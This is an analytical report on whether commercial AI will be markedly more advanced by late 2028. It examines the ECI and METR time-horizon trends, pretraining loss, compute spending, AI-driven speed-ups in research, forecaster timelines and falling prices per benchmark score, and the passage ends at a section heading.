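Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded answers. Two models that never took the same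 test still get scores on the same scale, because other models took both tests.

Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That is 20 points in 14 months, or about 17 a year. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives Epoch's trend for frontier models as 16.6 points a year.

These points work more like IQ points than like kilograms or hours. The step from 130 to 150 need not be the same size in practice as the step from 110 to 130, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. On a different but equally reasonable scale, a straight-line trend could become a curve.

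Naam notes that among the models in METR's sample, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 16.6 points a year, the time horizon would double 3.3 times a year, or once every 3.6 months. This is close to METR's own recent trend, but it is weak confirmation because the conversion rate comes from METR's data.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research.

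The finding that development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also comes from the AECI, on which Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3, and says the change is clear only if the data include models that Anthropic had not released. The public models alone could show one jump, at Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. Naam thinks a good part of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

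An index that covers only released models will show any acceleration late. METR calls such evidence "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe a faster pace until it has produced a better model.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch's April 2026 study tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

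The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others included a bent line, a quadratic and an exponential. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date and so represents a "singularity".

A flexible curve can always be made to fit the data used to build it, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to only the early models, measured its prediction error on models from the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve did best. To avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, they repeated the whole test on daily versions of the data.

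Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with one straight line from 2023. On these, the pair of separate lines fit best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a slope two to three times as steep would shorten a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

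Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on at least one measure, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. An exponential and a hyperbola may fit the same three years about equally well but give very different forecasts for the next two.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for those conditions. But Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

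The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks. A computer can easily mark the very large number of attempts at these tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Legal strategies and management decisions are harder to grade, and experts may disagree about the grade. Companies therefore train hardest on tasks that are easy to check. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so the tests over-represent the work on which AI improves fastest.

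WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a computer also scores its tasks. Easy checking seems to make rapid progress possible, but a company still has to train for similar tasks. The speed-up may therefore not apply to all the work customers might want done, and Epoch says it may be less general than the headline figures suggest.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's loss on a test text is calculated from these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Each token in the text gets a score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores.

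Suppose the three correct tokens in a very short text had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.73. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, about 2.1. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.1 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

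OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The table converts some of the results into numbers of equally likely options, assuming that OpenAI used the natural logarithm, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Equally likely options per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 |
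| The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Microsoft's figure can be compared with OpenAI's because, as Zvi reports, OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Microsoft puts its model roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

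The drop from 2.7 options to 2.1 is small, but it separates the first ChatGPT from a model that does original mathematics. The average includes many tokens that even a weak model predicts correctly, such as closing brackets and repeated names in a program, so the remaining gains come from the difficult ones. OpenAI's Pachocki adds that no model can reach zero loss, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. He expects smaller and smaller reductions in loss to bring larger and larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. If he is right, a flattening loss curve would not prove that progress had stopped.

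Pachocki also notes that developers test on different text and train on different mixtures, so their loss figures are not usually comparable. He adds that loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster can therefore extend the line to 0.70 without knowing what a model at that level will be able to do.

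For commercial AI, the most important limitation of loss as a measure is that it doesn't reflect training after the first stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve, which also falls over time, and explained that reinforcement learning doesn't show up in it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

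Kaplan's other comparisons, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, make the same point. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137, twelve points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. By Naam's rule that every five points doubles the length of task a model can handle, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 means o3 can handle tasks about 20 times as long, an improvement that the loss did not show.

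Ivanov estimated how much of AI progress is not explained by lower loss. He related ECI scores to loss and release date for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with public weights gained 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. He does not know whether the same share holds for the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. The result is also relevant to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss.

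### Is the 2026 acceleration real?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 published models, estimating from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The steep line covers only about nine months of releases, so its slope is much less certain than the earlier line's.

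Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about trends in AI, doubts that the shape of the curve reflects real progress. The test text is code, and companies have trained on more and more code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better even if it has not improved at anything else. Patel and Han avoided using loss in their data experiment for a similar reason.

OpenAI's post partly supports Ord. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data. Raschka welcomes the data as proof that pretraining still improves, but also lists choosing how much code to train on among the unglamorous sources of gains.

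Ivanov's results are evidence against Ord's doubt. He measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his main finding changed little whichever he used. But he tested no OpenAI models, and none of the releases responsible for the sudden drop. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

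There may also be an error in the other direction. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer method makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and loss per token goes up. The earlier part of the curve would then look too flat, and the contrast with 2026 too sharp. Zvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, though he notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

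The speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining is probably real, because GPT-6.2 and the models around it are clearly stronger in ways that don't depend on this measurement. The factor of seven is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast as a growth rate for AI in general.

### A projection to December 2028

The arithmetic of extending a time horizon is short:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

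METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in December 2026, counts 40 hours as a working week, and includes a five-month doubling time as a middle case.

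| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon in December 2027 | Growth in 24 months | Horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 3 weeks | 11× | 11 weeks |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 5 weeks | 28× | 28 weeks |
| 3.5 months | 11× | 11 weeks | 116× | 116 weeks |

All three rows start from the same model and use the same formula, but the projected task length at the end of 2028 ranges from under three months to more than two working years. The faster trend reaches 11 weeks a year earlier. Any single figure for 2028 therefore depends on a choice of trend, even if that choice isn't stated.

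If "markedly more advanced" means a fourfold gain, the slow trend falls just short in one year and the fast trend easily exceeds it. Over two years, even the slow trend gives more than a tenfold gain. It is therefore much safer to forecast a marked advance by late 2028 than by late 2027, provided the trend continues.

Progress over the past two years is closer to the fast trend. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 took 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 3.9 months. Epoch's test also supports relying on recent data, since separate lines for reasoning models predicted later results better than a single line for all models. A forecaster could reasonably use a doubling time of four months as the central estimate, which gives 64-fold growth in two years, and seven months as the cautious one.

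However, a trend based on a few points can easily mislead. When METR first suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, it had data on six models. Later data supported the suggestion, but Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much one uncertain measurement can change a trend. If its horizon was 12 hours, as METR estimated, horizons doubled every 3.4 months from o1 to February 2026 and every 5.2 months from then until November, which is a slowdown. If its true horizon was 5 hours, which METR's interval allows, the doubling times were 4.8 months before February and 3.0 months after, which is an acceleration.

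The projection also depends on its starting point. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. An equally wide interval around the 40-hour figure would add about as much uncertainty as the choice between the two trends, which differ by a factor of 11 after two years.

The whole projection is lower if it starts from everyday work. Naam's estimate for research tasks at OpenAI was 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. Eleven times that is about three hours, and 116 times is about 31 hours, which is still less than a working week. The fast trend may not apply here, because he finds OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

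Projections from OpenAI's loss data also depend on which past pace is used. At the pace since February 2026, a model's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in five or six months, while at the pace of the years before, that would take about three years.

The fast trend also extends beyond what METR can test. Its set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and nobody is likely to pay a group of skilled programmers to spend two years each on the same task to measure how long it takes. A claim in 2028 that a model has a two-year horizon would have to be based on a conversion like Todd's or on observing the model's work on real projects.

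## Test whether the trend will hold

The projection to 2028 holds only if the forces behind the past two years of progress keep working. Progress continued after many people said in 2025 that those forces had given out, and the reasons it continued help in judging the limits that AI companies face now.

### The slowdown people called in 2025

In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. Companies were reportedly getting too little improvement from ever larger pretraining runs to justify the cost. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

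GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and many people expected a similarly large leap. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford collected the views of testers with good track records, most of whom thought the model was an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real gain in mathematical work.

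According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for reasoning models let developers replace a lot of pretraining with a little post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance while cutting pretraining to $20 million, which reduces the total to about a ninth.

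OpenAI therefore concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it had, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. To stay on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have used around half of them for three months.

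Within months, programmers were describing a jump in what AI could do. Willison (2026), a programmer and well-known blogger, tagged their accounts "november-2025-inflection". One programmer he quotes kept giving Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex tasks that would take a person months, hoping to make them fail, but they kept getting the tasks right. The April 2026 Epoch study found faster progress on three of its four measures. Zvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

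The people who said AI progress was slowing were right about pretraining. OpenAI's own loss record later showed that its pretraining had barely improved for almost three years. But they mistook one stage of training for the whole process, and they judged the technology by a product whose size depended on a chip shortage and a race with a competitor.

Such calls may not always be wrong. OpenAI had a cheap alternative in 2025 because post-training took only about 1% of its training budget. It could multiply that share many times before the total bill rose much, but a company can do that only once.

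### Chips, power and money

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the supply of chips has to keep up. This has been easier because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has risen 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

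That head start is running out. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch data showing that capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would have grown only about 170-fold between January 2022 and spring 2026, so either growth has slowed or the two figures measure different things. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which covers research up to November 2026.

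Companies also have to secure enough power before they can use the chips. A site with several hundred thousand of the newest ones draws roughly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025, only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Other companies would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient. You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

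Spending is easier to measure, and Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so Anthropic's compute is growing about 5.2-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3.9-fold. At Anthropic, at least, that is enough to sustain fivefold growth in training runs for now.

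If Anthropic's bill keeps quadrupling each year, it will reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in all of 2025. Epoch AI expected the capital spending of the largest cloud companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Spending growth will probably slow before the end of 2028 unless AI revenue grows almost as fast.

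A slowdown in spending would reduce progress by less than one might expect, because better methods contribute about as much as more compute. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, a year of 5.2-fold growth in training compute adds about 0.28 units of capability, and a year of better methods adds about 0.30. The table is based on three assumptions: a company's training compute grows in step with its total compute, time horizons now double every four months, and this doubling slows in proportion to any slowdown in capability growth.

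| Yearly growth in a company's spending | Yearly growth in its compute | Capability gained per year | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 5.2× | 0.57 | 64× |
| 2× | 2.6× | 0.46 | 28× |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 0.30 | 9× |

Even with no growth in compute, the time horizon would rise ninefold by late 2028, more than the fourfold gain that could count as "markedly more advanced". This estimate, in the last row, is the least secure because it assumes that methods would improve just as fast without more chips. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they would not. If half of the gain from methods also disappeared, the time horizon would grow only about threefold.

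### The cost of running larger models

Larger models cost more per answer, and a chip that is serving customers cannot train the next model. By one estimate in Transformer, OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The final training run is a small part of the total. Epoch put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. A run ten times as expensive would cost about an eighth of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

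A company can reduce running costs by distilling a large model into a smaller one that it then sells. This gives very large models value beyond their own sales, but it also means customers may never use the largest model directly.

AI agents that do research add to the demand for chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 would cost about $600,000 if it continued at that rate for a working year of 250 days. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents therefore compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles to research shrink.

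### Data and the limits of reinforcement learning

In 2025 Epoch said that good text for pretraining might run short, and so might environments for reinforcement learning, which are sets of tasks with a way of grading each attempt. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 suggests that text is not yet a hard limit there. Environments may be a tighter constraint, because people still do much of the work of building them. OpenAI's agents succeed on only 29% of tasks that involve creating environments for training or testing models, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

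Reinforcement learning also has a cost problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts with 1% as much compute as pretraining, it would reach the current pretraining level in eight months at that rate.

| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
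| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first hundredfold increase in post-training compute only doubles the total cost of training, but the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that year has now passed.

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who doubts the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, made a more pessimistic argument in 2025. He studied OpenAI's published charts of mathematics exam scores against compute for o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more compute to produce the same improvement as 100 times more compute at inference. He thought it would need about a million times more to match the gain from one GPT generation. The early gains were feasible only because reinforcement learning started with so little compute.

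Critics replied that returns to pretraining had never worsened much, so companies could go back to enlarging it once they had the chips. Events in 2026 support them. OpenAI credits the recent fall in its loss mostly to long-term research and compute, roughly in line with Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Ord's estimate also rests on one exam and one early model, and better recipes may have improved the exchange rate since. But he is still right that reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than the whole compute budget, so companies need a better recipe, more pretraining or both.

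METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw no sign of a major one in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

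AI itself is the main thing that could speed up the trend. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, and OpenAI estimates that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at launching them (35%) or writing the code that serves models to users (25%). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

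These percentages are an imperfect measure of ability because researchers give models different tasks as they improve, so the mix in October may have been easier or harder than in March. People also still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's researchers, although some pretraining researchers had worked ideas out with Codex, and one said it had contributed an important insight.

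AI's effect on overall progress is harder to estimate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall in pretraining loss to automation, but in the same footnote OpenAI reports that AI has already made meaningful design contributions to its newest models. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher, at about 80% of the speed-up. If development now runs at twice its old pace, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be working 1.2 times as fast as before. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, METR's lower estimate, AI adds only about 0.24 of the old pace.

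The two companies' figures can both be right. Pachocki was describing pretraining over a period that began in February. METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which also reflects post-training, and its 80% applies to the pace in October. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, METR arrived at 80% by judgement. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI speeds up research there but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

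Evidence from outside the companies suggests smaller gains, though most of it concerns older models. In early 2025, a trial found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no gain. The true benefit may be larger, because the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the trial.

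METR also gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a version that was already very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. People spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain, which METR values at roughly $2,500. The best AI agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements costing up to about $3,300.

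### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2 to 2.2. To go much faster, the company would need AI to take over the remaining tasks, and OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main obstacles.

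In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a limit on the speed of progress that would remain even if AI did all the research. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If a company doubles its researchers, the new ones can help only if they have something different and useful to do, since repeating a discovery adds nothing. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

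The standard economic models of automated research leave this out. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, proposes that effective research effort is the smaller of the total effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up and recombine. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises the second amount. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress could still accelerate without limit. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the technology itself, the acceleration is weaker. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

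Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. He still expects full automation to bring a technological explosion. For a forecast to 2028, his argument is a reason not to assume that each doubling of AI labour doubles the pace of progress, but it gives no reason to expect slower progress than today's.

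### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different milestones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) answered 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before many of the year's results in mathematics. Surveys like this one average out individual errors, but people who pay little attention to a fast-moving field can share an outdated picture of it.

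In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the leading experts in every field by 2030. This is one person's judgement, based largely on an analogy with mathematics, where AI progressed far faster than he had expected. Pachocki draws the same analogy but notes that AI research depends more on experiments. A computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas testing a new training method takes chips and time. The analogy is strongest for ideas that researchers can test with little time and computing power, and weakest for those whose benefits appear only in very large models.

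The researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer estimate in a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research would feed on itself and produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, with 2040 as the median date for full automation. Thomas Kwa of METR used a formal model with eight parameters. According to METR, it projected in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032. The model makes its assumptions visible, but its projection depends on parameters that nobody has measured well.

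These dates don't settle whether commercial AI will be markedly more advanced by late 2028. Someone can expect that AI won't beat top professionals at every desk job until 2050 and still expect it to handle tasks ten times as long within two years. Erdil's 20% estimate and Patel's prediction differ on the most extreme outcomes, which affect the size of the risks but not whether a fourfold gain is likely.

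### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, and more significant ones in 2028 or later. But in 2026 one of its models began solving open problems in mathematics one after another, and AI helped to settle an 87-year-old question. OpenAI's forecast was about two years too cautious on mathematics, even though the company had every reason to talk up its products.

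People outside the large companies also underestimated progress. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was around 2, but its range goes down to 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast might still prove nearly right.

By thezvi's estimate, METR's finding at Anthropic puts the speed-up of research several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. But Naam compared the scenario with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the length of task AI can reliably finish had fallen well behind it. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on problems that a computer can check and overestimate it on messy work. The same pattern is likely to affect forecasts for 2028, so forecasters should specify which kind of task they mean.

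### Signs that would show a slowdown early

A reader can watch several measures, since a single measure can mislead badly, as it did with GPT-5. The last column of the table gives rough thresholds, mostly at or below half the present pace. The pace of the ECI comes from Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and the trend of 16.6 that Ivanov used. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025.

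| Sign | Latest reading | Reading that would suggest a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute spending | 4× a year at Anthropic, 3× at OpenAI | Below 1.5× at both |
| Frontier gain on the ECI | 14 to 17 points a year | Under 8 points in a year |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling by about 0.156 a year | Falling by less than 0.03 in a year |
| Agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | 46%, up 23 points in seven months | No rise for six months on a similar mix of tasks |
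| Time a model stays top of the ECI | About seven weeks | Six months or more |

The last row uses a count from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. A long stay at the top doesn't by itself show that progress has slowed, because GPT-4 led for about a year partly by being so far ahead of its rivals. Flattening loss doesn't show it either, because loss can level off near its lowest possible value while abilities keep growing.

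AI chip rental prices are another useful clue. Todd points out that faster progress in algorithms should push them up, because each chip becomes more valuable while the supply grows slowly. Falling prices would suggest that demand for AI was weakening if spending were also falling, but if spending were rising, they could just mean that more chips had arrived.

The table omits METR's time horizon because the newest estimates are too uncertain to show a change within a few months. The indices also lag because they mostly cover released models, so spending on compute is likely to give the earliest warning.

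When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, only one of the four signs with data for that period pointed to a slowdown. OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing about 1.8-fold that year, from roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. The top score on the ECI was rising by about 17 points a year, and the lead was changing hands often. OpenAI's loss, which outsiders could not see at the time, was almost flat. The result is reasonable, but this is a weak test because good thresholds are much easier to choose after the event. A sensible rule is to cut a forecast only after at least three signs have pointed the same way for six months.

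## Check whether the products people can buy improve too

The forecasts to 2028 are for the strongest models, and most rest on tests that researchers designed. The argument for regulating commercial AI also depends on customers getting the improvement, and they might not. A company can keep its best model for selected partners, or charge more for it than most jobs are worth. The model may make mistakes that someone has to find and fix. A firm may also need months to change how its staff work before it gains anything.

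The products people can buy have clearly improved, at least in their makers' tests. Anthropic's strongest public model in late 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort settings on both tests, which takes more computing, so a customer on a tight budget may see a smaller gain.

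### What a fixed level of ability costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They recovered AI model price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and took the lowest price for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which Epoch AI had recorded, to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. This is a fairer measure than the price per token, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use a great many tokens.

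They then fitted an equation to the results:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date in years. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in price at a constant score, so a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The main results cover only models worth buying, meaning no earlier model was both better and cheaper.

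| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The evidence that prices have fallen for programming is weak, because it rests on 13 data points and the interval includes a rise in price. For science and mathematics the fall in price is well established, but it is slower than OpenAI's estimate of 40-fold a year. If prices fall five- to ten-fold a year, a job that cost $100 in late 2024 would cost $1 to $4 two years later. At OpenAI's rate, it would cost 6 cents.

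Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

Prices can fall because methods improve, chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, those prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better methods. The price across all models fell 5.3-fold, so thinner profits explain the remaining factor of about 1.15. For mathematics, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for thinner profits. That part of the trend cannot last, because sellers can cut their profits only to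 zero.

### Why the best models cost more to run

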